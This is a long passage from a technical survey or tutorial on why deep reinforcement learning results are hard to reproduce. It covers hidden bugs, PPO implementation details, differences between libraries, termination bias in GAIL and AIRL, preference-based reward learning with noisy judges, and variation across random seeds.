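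A ledger can't detect mistakes inside the environment or the training code. It would probably have missed both of Rahtz's normalisation mistakes, because they were in the code that processed the data after it arrived. Gou and Lu also chose the faults themselves, and tested only one algorithm from one library on simulated tasks with frequent rewards and no images. They warn that the policies might not survive the same faults when rewards are rare, episodes are long, or the agent learns from images or on a real robot. Atari, which most of the small projects chose, involves images and often long episodes.

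Even with those limits, the experiment undermines the most common argument that an RL program is correct, which is that the agent learned. Gou and Lu had relied on that argument for their own system. Such faults also occur outside experiments. In version 1.3 of Gymnasium, the standard library of RL environments, one mode failed to log the first reward of every episode after an environment's first episode, so an episode with a return of 15 over five steps was logged as 14 over four.

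Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026), in *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, found five silent faults in their own comparison of programs that send electric cars to charging stations. In one, the code scaled the length of a detour to between 0 and 1 for the network, then passed the scaled number to a reward function that divided it by 10,000 again. This shrank the penalty for long detours to about a ten-thousandth of its intended size for the two neural-network agents. A simpler agent received the distance in metres and kept the full penalty, so the agents were not solving the same problem.

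Another fault meant that two agents with the same seed soon faced different charging station failures. One random number generator decided both when stations failed and what the agents did at random, but DQN drew up to 64 numbers from it at each learning step and the random baseline drew one. Moumni and colleagues confirmed this cause, but correcting the fault didn't change their conclusion. They audited a single project, so they can't tell how common such faults are.

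### What PPO does beyond its formula

Two fault-free programs can also differ a great deal, and researchers have studied this most closely for PPO. After collecting a batch of experience, PPO compares the new policy with the old one through the ratio

ρ = probability of the action under the new policy / probability under the old policy

and maximises the average of

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

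A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action was than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. It relies on a value network, which predicts future return. With ε = 0.2, if the old policy took a good action half the time, raising its probability above 0.6 does not increase the formula's value any further. This clipping is meant to keep each update small. TRPO, the older algorithm that PPO was meant to simplify, explicitly limits the average difference between the old and new policies, but enforcing that limit takes more computation.

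The 2017 PPO paper reported that PPO outperformed TRPO, and people attributed the improvement to PPO's clipping. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) noticed that OpenAI's PPO program also contained nine other changes, which the PPO paper barely described or left out and the TRPO programs lacked. They trained both algorithms with and without these changes on three simulated robots, using at least 80 agents for each average.

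| Average return | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO with the changes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with them | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

People had been comparing PPO with the changes to TRPO without them. On Hopper, PPO leads by 470 points in that comparison, by 99 when neither algorithm has the changes, and by 47 when both do. On Humanoid, TRPO leads by 224 when both have them.

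Engstrom and colleagues concluded that the code-level changes matter more than the choice of algorithm, and their numbers support that. Their further claim that the algorithm makes no significant difference once the changes are equal is too strong. On Walker2d and Humanoid, the upgraded versions of PPO and TRPO differ by more than the uncertainty in their averages. The Humanoid result may also favour TRPO unfairly, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of changes for TRPO but used OpenAI's standard combination for PPO.

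They also removed the clipping from PPO and searched for the best combination of the other changes. The best version without clipping matched ordinary PPO on Humanoid, came close on Hopper, and scored clearly lower on Walker2d (2,867 against 3,292). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises this as PPO performing "indistinguishably" without clipping, which is true of only some tasks.

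Clipping does less than people assumed because it has no effect on the first step. PPO takes several steps on each batch, and before the first one the old and new policies are identical, so every ratio is 1. If that step is large, it can carry a ratio well past 1.2. Clipping then removes the gradient that would push the ratio further, but doesn't pull the policy back. Engstrom and colleagues measured the ratios on Humanoid and found that the largest ones regularly exceeded the limit. How far the policy moves therefore depends heavily on the size of the steps, which several of the nine changes affect.

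### Three of the nine changes

**Reward scaling.** Before training on a reward, the program divides it by the standard deviation of the values a running total has taken so far. At each step, it updates this total by multiplying it by the discount factor and adding the new reward. If the standard deviation is 10 early in training, a reward of 5 becomes 0.5. If the agent improves and the standard deviation reaches 50, the same reward becomes 0.1.

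The value network predicts sums of rewards. The gradient of its squared error grows with the size of the error, so without scaling, a task with returns in the thousands would produce far larger updates than a task with returns near 1. Scaling the rewards lets one learning rate work for both. Somebody who follows the PPO paper's formula and trains on raw rewards will need different settings and may conclude that the published ones are wrong.

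The paper trains the value network by ordinary squared error, but OpenAI's program uses value clipping. It also computes the error for a clipped prediction, which may differ from the old prediction by at most ε, and uses the larger of the two errors. Suppose the old prediction was 1.0, the target is 2.0 and ε is 0.2. When the new prediction reaches 1.5, its squared error is 0.25, but the clipped prediction is 1.2 and has a squared error of 0.64. The program uses 0.64, which doesn't change if the prediction moves a little, so the gradient is zero and the prediction gets no further push towards the target from this batch.

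A value-clipping limit of 0.2 is reasonable if returns are around 1 but tiny if they are in the hundreds, so value clipping without reward scaling could slow learning badly. Engstrom and colleagues found no evidence that value clipping helps, and a larger study by Andrychowicz and colleagues in 2021 suggested that it hurts.

In the program's settings for robotics tasks, the learning rate falls linearly from 0.0003 to zero over the run, so late updates hardly change the policy. This decay helps limit the size of the policy changes, which clipping doesn't do reliably. In the measurements on Humanoid, the change in PPO's policy from one update to the next peaked about halfway through training and then shrank, but without the nine changes it kept growing. Learning-rate decay is a likely cause of the difference, though Engstrom and colleagues didn't separately test its effect on the size of the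 policy changes.

The schedule also makes the result depend on the planned length of the run. After one million steps, the learning rate is zero in a run planned for one million steps but still 0.00015 in a run planned for two million, so stopping the longer run halfway doesn't reproduce the shorter one.

To see which changes mattered, Engstrom and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of these three and a fourth, how the program sets the network's starting weights. They searched for the best learning rate separately for each combination. Reaching the highest scores required reward scaling, learning-rate decay and the special starting weights. Testing all nine changes this way wasn't feasible, so the contributions of the other five are less clear. They also thank Chloe Hsu for finding a bug in their first implementation of PPO and TRPO, which suggests that such mistakes are hard to avoid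 even when you're looking for them.

### Thirty-seven details

Anyone who wants to match OpenAI's PPO exactly has to copy many implementation details. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) lists 13 that apply to every task, nine for Atari, nine for robotics and six for special kinds of network or action. A reimplementation with all of them, built for the post, produced learning curves close to the original's. One detail is a constant in the optimiser that OpenAI set to 0.00001. The PPO paper doesn't mention it, and users can't change it without editing the code. Another detail makes the agent press the fire button at the start of some Atari games, and apparently nobody at DeepMind or OpenAI remembers where it came from.

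By default, the program runs one copy of the Atari game per processor. Each copy adds 128 steps to a batch, so the same code trains on batches of 512 steps on a machine with four processors and 2,048 steps on a machine with 16.

The ICLR Blog Track post doesn't show that all 37 details are necessary, although *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* claims that leaving out any of them gives materially different results. The post didn't test the details one by one, and it reports earlier findings that several make little difference. It aimed to copy the program faithfully, including parts that don't help. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Liu and Von Werra, 2024) later gave a similar list for OpenAI's first code for training language models on human preferences.

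OpenAI also kept changing the official program. The PPO paper reports a score of 274.8 on Breakout, while OpenAI's 2018 benchmark of a rewritten version gives 114.3. The ICLR Blog Track post reports about 409 from its own test of the final version, from 2020, but doesn't identify which revisions changed the score. A new PPO program that scores 250 on Breakout would therefore be slightly below the paper, far above the 2018 benchmark and far below the final code.

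### The environment has settings too

Some of the details in the list change the task rather than PPO itself. Castro (2025) argues in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that researchers are careless about this distinction. They define an algorithm for an abstract problem with states, actions, rewards and rules for what happens next. Then they test it on a benchmark such as Atari without stating which parts of the software correspond to which parts of the definition.

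In the usual setup, the agent picks an action only every fourth frame, the program repeats that action in between, and the network receives a stack of four processed images rather than just the current screen. The program also clips every reward to between −1 and 1, so the agent can't tell a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000. Many games use only some of the 18 joystick actions. Castro trained DQN on five games with five seeds each and found that changing the frame settings, the set of actions or the treatment of lost lives could change the scores a lot.

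The defaults for these settings differ between libraries. CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 end the episode when the player loses a life, whereas Dopamine and Gymnasium don't. Two researchers can therefore each run DQN on Breakout with the default settings, describe their experiments in the same words, and train agents on different problems. Castro recommends neither setting over the other, but wants researchers to state which they used. He also wants them to put less effort into high scores and more into understanding why an algorithm works.

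Time limits cause a similar problem. In Cart Pole the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step that the pole stays up, and the standard version stops after 500 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that could balance the pole forever would have a future return of 100. If the program treats the time limit as a pause, the value target for the last step is 1 + 0.99 × 100, or 100. If it treats the limit as a real ending, like a fall, the target is 1. The pole looks the same at step 500 as at step 200, so treating the limit as an ending gives the value network contradictory targets for the same situation.

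*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* ranks the handling of time limits as the most consequential implementation detail. That may be right for some tasks, but mistakes in it can be very hard to see. When Gou and Lu reported every time limit on Pendulum as a real ending, neither curve check caught the error with any of the three seeds. OpenAI's official PPO handles time limits incorrectly, and the ICLR Blog Track post deliberately copies the mistake because a corrected program would no longer match the original.

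### Five libraries, one algorithm

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reported that the choice of code affects scores, but most people install a library and assume that its PPO is the same as everyone else's. The libraries' published benchmarks are hard to compare because they use different numbers of training steps and different versions of the tasks.

In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled comparison of PPO from OpenAI's Baselines, Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL, RLlib and Tianshou. They gave all five implementations the same settings and used each to train five agents per game on 56 Atari games, for a total of 1,400 runs. The whole study used about 10,000 GPU hours, far beyond any small project's budget.

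Half of the PPO runs with Baselines, Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL beat a professional human tester's score, but fewer than 15% did with RLlib and Tianshou. The PPO code in those two libraries may not be faulty. Tianshou's developers traced the problem to a misleading example in their documentation, which Hundal and colleagues had followed. RLlib's developers had not responded about PPO, and Hundal and colleagues accept that they may have configured it wrongly. A user who follows the official example still gets the low score, whether or not the code is faulty.

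The three better libraries looked equally good overall but differed significantly on nine games. Hundal and colleagues read the source code and found that Baselines allowed longer episodes, while the other two stopped at 108,000 frames, or half an hour of play. When they set the same limit in Baselines, its average score in Atlantis fell from about 2.1 million to 850,000, close to the other two libraries' scores. In Double Dunk and Tennis, its scores rose to match the other libraries'. They also found differences in how the libraries clip and average gradients, but switching those features off didn't remove the discrepancies.

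The implementations still scored differently on six games. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because testing 56 games at the usual 5% threshold would show about three differences even if the implementations were equivalent. The difference on Chopper Command isn't due to chance, since Baselines scored 914 and the others scored 5,519 and 6,057. When Hundal and colleagues reported the remaining differences, the developers of Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL pointed to two further inconsistencies that might explain them, in the handling of time limits and in value clipping.

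Differences like these can change a study's conclusions. Hundal and colleagues repeated part of a 2017 study that had recommended settings for DDPG, another RL algorithm, on HalfCheetah. They followed the original settings but used Stable-Baselines3's version of DDPG.

| Setting tested | Best in the 2017 study | With Stable-Baselines3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network size | layers of 400 and 300 units | no better than layers of 100 and 100 |
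| Reward scale | no scaling | no option better than another |
| Batch size | 128 | 128 |

Two of the three recommendations disappeared, although no previously worse option became the clear winner in either case. With five agents per option, random seeds may account for part of the change. Hundal and colleagues conclude that the 2017 results hold for the program that produced them but may not hold for another program with the same name.

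This matters most when a paper compares two algorithms. If the new method builds on Stable-Baselines3 and the PPO baseline comes from RLlib, the choice of library could affect the results more than the choice of method. Hundal and colleagues found 23 papers, published from 2017 to 2024, that assumed implementations were interchangeable. Some used a different implementation from the original, and others switched between two implementations of one algorithm within a study. Nobody has rerun most of them to see which conclusions would change.

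## Why is a learned reward harder to get right than a given one?

A program that learns its reward has all the problems of ordinary RL, plus a second network to train at the same time. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) compared learned and given rewards on very small tasks, such as sorting four numbers or walking to the middle of a grid. PPO with the true reward came close to the best possible score with most seeds. DRLHP, which had to learn the reward from a synthetic oracle, reached expert level with some seeds and did little better than random with others. The tasks have no images and very short episodes, so most of the usual explanations for a bad run don't apply.

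### Two networks that train each other

In DRLHP, the policy produces the clips, so it determines which behaviour the reward model learns about. The reward model determines which behaviour the policy moves towards. A mistake in either one therefore affects the other's training data.

In the seven-cell corridor, where the left end gives 1 and the right end gives 10, an ordinary RL agent receives the 10 the first time it reaches the right end. A DRLHP agent receives the reward model's prediction instead, which is close to arbitrary if no comparison so far has included the right end. The left end has already won some comparisons, so its predicted reward is probably higher. Training then moves the policy to the left, and clips of the right end become too rare for anyone to have the chance to prefer one.

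According to Freire and colleagues, DRLHP gets stuck because the reward model gives an unseen good state a random predicted reward, which is likely to be worse than that of a mediocre state it already knows. The policy then learns to avoid the good state, which can stay underrated for the whole run. If the model instead overrates an unseen state, the error tends to correct itself, because the policy goes there, clips of it turn up in the comparisons, and the predicted reward falls.

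Branching, one of the DERAIL tasks, is a severe example of this. The agent makes ten choices between two options and earns a reward only if all ten are right. A random policy succeeds in one episode out of 1,024, so in a run of 500,000 steps, or 50,000 episodes, it would succeed about 49 times. DRLHP has to reach the goal several times, and the successful clips have to be among those compared, before the reward model changes much. It did worse than methods that learn from demonstrations, which can copy the right sequence.

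In the grid task, the agent sees its own coordinates along with a list of random numbers that it should ignore. DRLHP's average return was higher with 50 random numbers than with 5, even though more of them ought to make the task harder. With 500, it fell again. Freire and colleagues suspect that the noise keeps the policy from settling too early, so the clips stay varied.

They then tried three repairs:

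- The policy learns more slowly, so it keeps trying different actions for longer.
- When the program records clips for comparison, the agent takes a random action 10% of the time.
- The agent gets a bonus for situations that have rarely appeared in comparisons.

All three improved the scores on Branching, though slower learning helped only a little. The random actions gave the most consistent results, with returns similar to or well above the original's on every task. The bonus also helped on some tasks, but with it the agent did badly on two tasks with many possible states, probably because it spent too much time exploring. Random actions are worth trying first because they take only a few lines of code. The test tasks were far simpler than Atari games, however, so there is little reason to expect the same gains there.

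*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes another approach. PEBBLE, a successor to DRLHP, trains the policy to visit as many different situations as possible before anyone compares any clips. *PB²* (2025) goes further and trains a population of policies instead of one.

The reward model also keeps changing, so the same action can earn 0.3 early in training and −0.1 later. PEBBLE reuses old experience, and each time the reward model changes, it recalculates all the stored rewards. A reimplementation that skipped this step would run without an error message, but the policy would learn from a mix of rewards from several versions of the model.

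Learning from demonstrations has a similar problem, because the classifier that supplies the reward trains alongside the policy. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) first trained some agents to copy the expert's actions. These agents' policies usually got worse soon after the main training began, because the classifier and the value network were still random. By the end, the pretraining had made very little difference on most tasks.

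### Why the zero point matters

Comparisons between clips of equal length don't fix the zero point of the reward scale. Adding a constant c to the reward for every step raises the sum for each n-step clip by nc, so the predicted preference stays the same. This does no harm if all episodes have the same length, because every policy's return changes by the same amount. But if episodes can end early, c can change which policy is best.

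In the corridor, each step costs 0.1. Here are the returns, without discounting, for three ways of behaving:

| Constant added to each step | Straight to the left end (2 steps) | Straight to the right end (4 steps) | Pacing in the middle for 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.8 | 9.6 | −10 |
| +1 | 2.8 | 13.6 | 90 |
| −5 | −9.2 | −10.4 | −510 |

With the true reward, walking to the right end is best. Adding 1 to every reward makes pacing back and forth far better than walking straight to either end. Subtracting 5 makes it best to end the episode as fast as possible, even at the worse end. All three versions give the same predictions for any pair of clips of equal length, so more comparisons of this kind would not distinguish them. Rahtz's program shifts the predicted rewards to a mean of zero, which fixes the added constant, but not necessarily at the right value for the task.

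*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) reports that without a correction for this problem, learning from comparisons failed badly with both synthetic and human answers. One way to fix the offset is to compare clips of different lengths. If one clip has two steps and the other has four, the constant adds 2c to one sum and 4c to the other, so the answer carries some information about c. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) added pairs of clips that reduce the ambiguity, and the learned rewards then led to near-optimal behaviour more often on every dataset. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by changing the environments so that episodes didn't end early.

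Freire and colleagues built two tasks to expose the problem. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states for up to ten steps, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns 1 in the first task, so the agent should keep going, and −1 in the second, so it should end the episode immediately. The version of DRLHP they tested compares only clips of equal length, and in each task any two such clips have the same true total reward. The reward model therefore learns nothing from the comparisons and keeps its random starting values throughout training. Some runs reached expert level by luck, and others behaved at random.

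### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

In GAIL and AIRL, termination bias comes from the reward formulas themselves, as Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues showed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018). Let D be the classifier's estimate of the probability that an action came from the expert, as in AIRL. Researchers have turned D into a reward in several ways:

| D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D), used in AIRL |
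| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

All three formulas give more reward for behaviour that resembles the expert's, but −log(1 − D) is never negative and log D is never positive. Most programs count the reward after an episode ends as zero. An agent trained with −log(1 − D) therefore gives up a positive reward for every remaining step when it ends an episode early, while an agent trained with log D avoids further penalties.

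Suppose the policy imitates the expert perfectly, so the discriminator's output D is 0.5 everywhere. If the reward is −log(1 − D), each step earns 0.69, so an episode of ten steps earns 6.9 and one of 100 steps earns 69. The agent gets a higher return by prolonging the episode, even if the expert finished in ten steps. If the reward is log D, the returns are −6.9 and −69, so the agent does better by ending the episode as soon as possible, even if the expert was keeping a robot upright.

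AIRL's formula gives a reward of zero when the classifier's output, D, is 0.5, and a negative reward when D is lower. Early in training, the classifier can easily tell a new agent from the expert, so D is low and most rewards are negative. Agents therefore often learn to end the episode quickly instead of imitating the expert.

Kostrikov and colleagues worked through a task with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another policy goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again, and only then to the goal. For a classifier that has learned to separate these two policies as well as possible, the step from state 1 to state 2 has D = 1/2, the step to the goal has D = 2/3, and the step back has D = 0. Using −log(1 − D), these give rewards of 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two returns are

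expert: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78

loop: 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 = 2.44

The policy with the pointless detour earns more than the expert it should imitate. (The paper prints 0.3 and 0.477 for the two positive rewards, which are base-10 logarithms. The loop still wins with those.)

They correct this by letting the classifier set a reward for having finished. When an episode ends, the program moves the agent into an artificial absorbing state, which it can never leave. The program adds this state to both the expert's recordings and the agent's, and marks it with an extra input to the network. If the expert finishes and the agent doesn't, the classifier learns that the absorbing state is typical of the expert and gives it a high reward.

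If D is 0.5 everywhere, including in the absorbing state, each step there also earns 0.69. At a discount factor of 0.99, those future rewards sum to about 68.6, the same as the agent would get by continuing forever, so the formula no longer favours either choice. The program could add this sum to the last reward, but Kostrikov and colleagues found that much less stable than letting the value network learn it.

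They tested the correction on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. With −log(1 − D) and no absorbing state, the agent failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations. With the correction, it learned quickly.

Someone who implements GAIL correctly can therefore get good scores on a walking robot but fail on a task where speed matters. The failure would look like a bug in the new code, even though the formula causes it.

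### Good scores from useless rewards

Termination bias can also make a broken program appear to work. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the classifier's output at 0.5 for every action, so the program used no demonstrations. In the Hopper task, the agent still reached a return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's, and outperformed a policy trained to copy the expert's actions. The fixed output gave the agent a constant reward of 0.69 per step, which was enough to teach it to stay upright. A hopping robot that stays upright for longer usually scores more.

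GAIL usually gets well above a third of the expert's score, so its classifier contributes something. But a small project can't conclude that its classifier works just because its Hopper agent is improving.

The same thing happens in offline RL, which trains a policy only on saved recordings. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports that many offline algorithms do surprisingly well on popular datasets even when every reward is replaced with zero or another constant. If the recordings contain only expert behaviour, staying close to them is enough to do well. Performance with these rewards drops a lot when the recordings are random or come from many different tasks, as in a maze where the agent travels to randomly chosen places.

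A control run can detect this. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes training on each dataset with zero, random and sign-reversed rewards before using it to test preference learning. If these wrong rewards also lead to good scores, the dataset can't be used to tell whether a method has learned the right one. For someone rebuilding GAIL, a single run with the classifier fixed at 0.5 serves the same purpose and takes no more compute than any other run.

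### Implementations with opposite biases

Most people who use GAIL or AIRL download an implementation, and implementations differ in their termination bias. Freire and colleagues tested three versions of GAIL on their two early-ending tasks: one from Stable Baselines, one from imitation (a library of reward-learning and imitation methods), and one from code by Justin Fu, the first author of the AIRL paper.

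| GAIL from | Each step earns 1, so the agent should continue | Each step earns −1, so the agent should stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Baselines | expert level | worse than random |
| imitation | expert level | worse than random |
| Fu's code | worse than random | expert level |

Each version of GAIL had a fixed bias for or against ending episodes, and it succeeded on tasks which that bias happened to suit. A researcher who tested only one task would therefore conclude that one version was excellent and another was broken.

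Termination bias can't explain all the differences. In Parabola, a simple task where all episodes have the same length, the agent moves sideways at a constant speed and adjusts its height to follow a curve. The newer version of AIRL in the imitation library came close to expert level on this task, but the version by Fu, AIRL's first author, did worse than random.

This doesn't mean the original AIRL results were wrong. Freire and colleagues used mostly default settings and did no tuning, so Fu's version might have needed different settings for this task. Fu's version also beat the one in imitation on a task of walking to a goal in a large grid. And Gleave and Toyer, who wrote *DERAIL* with two others, had also helped write imitation, so the comparison wasn't fully independent. Still, each average came from 15 seeds, so bad luck is unlikely to explain a gap between near-expert and worse-than-random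 performance.

Simple tasks like these can help a small project distinguish faults that look the same in bigger tasks. A low score on Atari could come from poor exploration, termination bias, noisy inputs or an ordinary bug, whereas each DERAIL task tests for mainly one problem. In one task, the agent starts in a part of the environment that the expert never visited, so the demonstrations can't show it what to do. DRLHP was the only method that succeeded, because it learns from comparisons between clips of the agent's own behavior. Letting the policy choose the data in this way is a weakness on Branching.

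### Which choices matter in imitation

Orsini and colleagues took the opposite approach and tested many settings at once. They wrote one program that covered more than 50 choices found in GAIL, AIRL and related methods, from the reward formula to the size of the networks. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated robotics tasks, mostly with randomly chosen combinations of settings. They judged each option by the score that only the best 5% of its combinations exceeded. Someone who tries 13 random combinations has about an even chance of reaching that score, so the results are relevant to people with small budgets.

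Their findings confirm that termination bias matters in practice. On five of the tasks, episodes vary in length and better behaviour makes them longer. On these tasks, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas, but its advantage disappeared when an absorbing state was added. Much of its apparent success had therefore come from its bias towards survival. Published comparisons of reward formulas on such tasks are hard to interpret if they leave out the absorbing state.

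Whether and how the observations were normalised often mattered more than the reward formula or the RL algorithm. Normalisation, the same kind of step that went wrong in Rahtz's program, could help a lot or hurt a lot. The program can calculate the mean and spread from the expert's recordings or from the agent's own experience. Which works better depends on the task, so a paper that just says "we normalised the observations" leaves out an important detail.

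A classifier that becomes too accurate can make training difficult, and researchers have designed special regularisation methods to prevent this. Orsini and colleagues found that dropout and weight decay, both standard in ordinary machine learning, often did about as well, so a simpler program may be enough. On the four easiest tasks, agents did excellently without any regularisation. Earlier work had called one of the special methods necessary after testing only one combination of the other settings.

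Testing one setting at a time is risky because the settings interact. Without regularisation, the classifier worked best with a learning rate of 0.000001, which is 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy. Someone who used the same rate for both and then added regularisation would see a big improvement and conclude that regularisation was essential, when lowering the classifier's learning rate might have achieved much of the same gain.

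The results also depended on who gave the demonstrations. AIRL's formula was best with recordings of trained agents, but −log(1 − D) was best with recordings of people. The two kinds of recordings differ. For example, people pause to think, and they decided for themselves when a task was finished, while the agent's episodes always lasted 200 steps. Only two environments, opening a door and hammering a nail, had usable human recordings, so it's unclear how general this result is. But many papers test imitation only on recordings of trained agents, so someone who follows their advice with human data may get worse results without making a mistake.

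Orsini and colleagues also used the true reward to choose the best settings. That isn't possible in a project that learns a reward because nobody can write it down. Researchers then have to judge settings by watching the agent, or by measurements such as the classifier's accuracy, which may have little to do with how well the agent behaves.

Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, automatically tuned a range of imitation methods in a common setup. Their main recommendation was to consider methods that don't train a classifier against the policy. A small project that only needs an agent to imitate an expert should probably take this advice, but it doesn't help someone trying to reproduce GAIL.

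### Judges who make mistakes

People make mistakes that a synthetic oracle doesn't. To study the difference, Lee and colleagues built several simulated judges. One picks the wrong clip 10% of the time. Another follows the probability formula, so it's often wrong when two clips are nearly equal. Others give more weight to the end of a clip, call similar clips equal, or skip a pair if both clips are poor.

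Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and PrefPPO (their reimplementation of DRLHP with PPO) on four robotics tasks with ten runs each. Both methods did fairly well with the perfect judge and with the judges that skipped pairs or declared ties, but often did badly with the two judges that could pick the wrong clip.

A few random mistakes may do so much damage because no set of rewards can fit the comparisons they produce. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time, the better clip of any pair wins 90% of its comparisons. To predict 0.9, the reward model needs the two clips' summed rewards to differ by log(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2. Now suppose there are three clips, with A better than B and B better than C. If A is 2.2 above B and B is 2.2 above C, then A is 4.4 above C, and the model predicts that A beats C 98.8% of the time, when the true figure is still 90%. The model therefore has to predict the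 wrong win rate for at least one of the three pairs.

To deal with such errors, Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random. The formula Lee and colleagues give for both methods doesn't include this assumption, so their experiment isn't quite a test of the original DRLHP. They did try label smoothing, which trains the model towards a slightly less certain answer, but it didn't help.

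In tests on a four-legged robot, choosing the pairs about which the reward models were least certain worked better than choosing pairs at random. Earlier results with DRLHP were less favourable to this kind of selection, but both findings may be right for their own tasks.

More recent methods try to detect wrong answers and discard them. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested one of the best known, RIME, against PEBBLE and two other methods without such a filter. They argue that people are more likely to be wrong when two clips look alike or the important detail is hard to see, so real mistakes aren't spread evenly over all pairs. They therefore simulated judges whose mistakes depended on what the clips showed, with 10% to 40% of answers wrong, and ran each experiment five times.

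In most settings, methods with no filter could do better than RIME. A filter that works on random mistakes may miss mistakes that follow a pattern, because the reward model can learn the pattern as if it were part of the task. On a walking task, though, RIME coped better with mistakes related to the forces in the robot's joints than with random ones. In effect, Li and colleagues tested whether the broader claim of robustness holds with a different judge, and often it didn't. They didn't show that RIME's original results were wrong, since its designers had developed it for random mistakes.

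One of the simulated judges is especially relevant to DRLHP because it gives wrong answers on the pairs the reward model is least certain about, and DRLHP favours those pairs when selecting what to show people. If people also find these pairs difficult, DRLHP may be collecting their least reliable answers.

Li and colleagues wanted to include TREND, a newer filtering method, but its code wasn't public. When code is available, a rerun can go smoothly. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) reports running the official, unmodified code of an earlier method, CPL, with four seeds. The scores closely matched the published ones on every task except a plate-sliding one. In this test, CPL learned from a fixed set of saved comparisons, so its policy couldn't affect its training data. That probably made the result easier to reproduce than a DRLHP result would be.

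## How many runs does it take to trust a result?

The rerun of CPL used four seeds, and *DERAIL* averaged over 15. Whether either number is enough depends on how much the runs vary and how small a difference you want to detect.

### What makes two runs differ

A seed usually controls several kinds of randomness. To separate them, Nagarajan and colleagues wrote a version of DQN in which they could fix each kind or let it vary. They trained five agents on Breakout for each row of this table.

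| What differed between the five runs | Average final score | Standard deviation | Deviation as share of average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0 | 0% |
| Which stored experiences the program trained on | 132.8 | 8.9 | 7% |
| Rounding on the GPU | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12% |
| Random exploratory actions | 126.9 | 21.4 | 17% |
| Randomness in the game | 29.0 | 10.9 | 38% |
| Starting weights of the network | 108.6 | 47.4 | 44% |

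The runs in the GPU row shared all their seeds and still came out differently. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the last digit of the sum. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and by default the order can change from run to run. These differences took tens of thousands of steps to change any of the agents' actions, and after that the scores drifted apart.

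Nagarajan and colleagues made the game random by having it repeat the agent's previous action 25% of the time instead of carrying out the new one. This also made Breakout harder, which probably explains the low average in that row.

The percentages are rough because five runs give only a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a measured standard deviation of 15.7 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 9 to 45. The order of the rows also depends on which score is used. Using each agent's best score during training instead of its last raises the 7% for stored experiences to 21%, because one agent briefly scored over 200.

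PyTorch, the library they used, has a setting that makes GPU arithmetic repeatable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that the setting can slow training and may not cover every operation.

Programs that run in parallel add another source of variation. Robot simulators often exchange messages with the agent's program, and an action can reach the simulator a few physics steps earlier or later depending on how the computer schedules its work. Haridevan, Kang and Shan (*GzDRL*, 2026) compared this arrangement with a single program in which agent and simulator take turns. They started a simulated drone from the same state 100 times. Its flight paths drifted apart with messages but were effectively identical with the single program. They then trained PPO to make the drone hover. Five runs with the same seed all scored 18.43, and every saved network was identical. Five runs with different seeds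 averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27.

The five identical runs count as one when judging PPO. They are useful for debugging. If somebody tidies up the code and the same seed no longer gives the same network, the tidying changed what the code does. But testing whether a change makes the agent better on average requires runs with new seeds.

A trained agent doesn't get the same score in every game either. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, trained agents with three algorithms on five Atari games, using ten seeds for each combination, and had every agent play 100 games. The Q*bert agents trained with an algorithm called A2C had two clusters of scores. Their average, 2,425, fell between the clusters, and hardly any games ended with a score near it. Extra test games take little computation because they need no training, but they only measure that one agent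 more precisely.

*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tests whether seeds matter beyond this noise, using a cheap robot arm that learned from demonstrations. Four copies of one model, trained with different seeds, succeeded in 1, 3, 4 and 7 of ten attempts. The arm never started moving in 8, 7, 4 and 0 attempts, respectively, a pattern that has a 0.1% probability if the seeds make no difference. When the arm did move, all four copies did about equally well.

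### Ten runs, split in two

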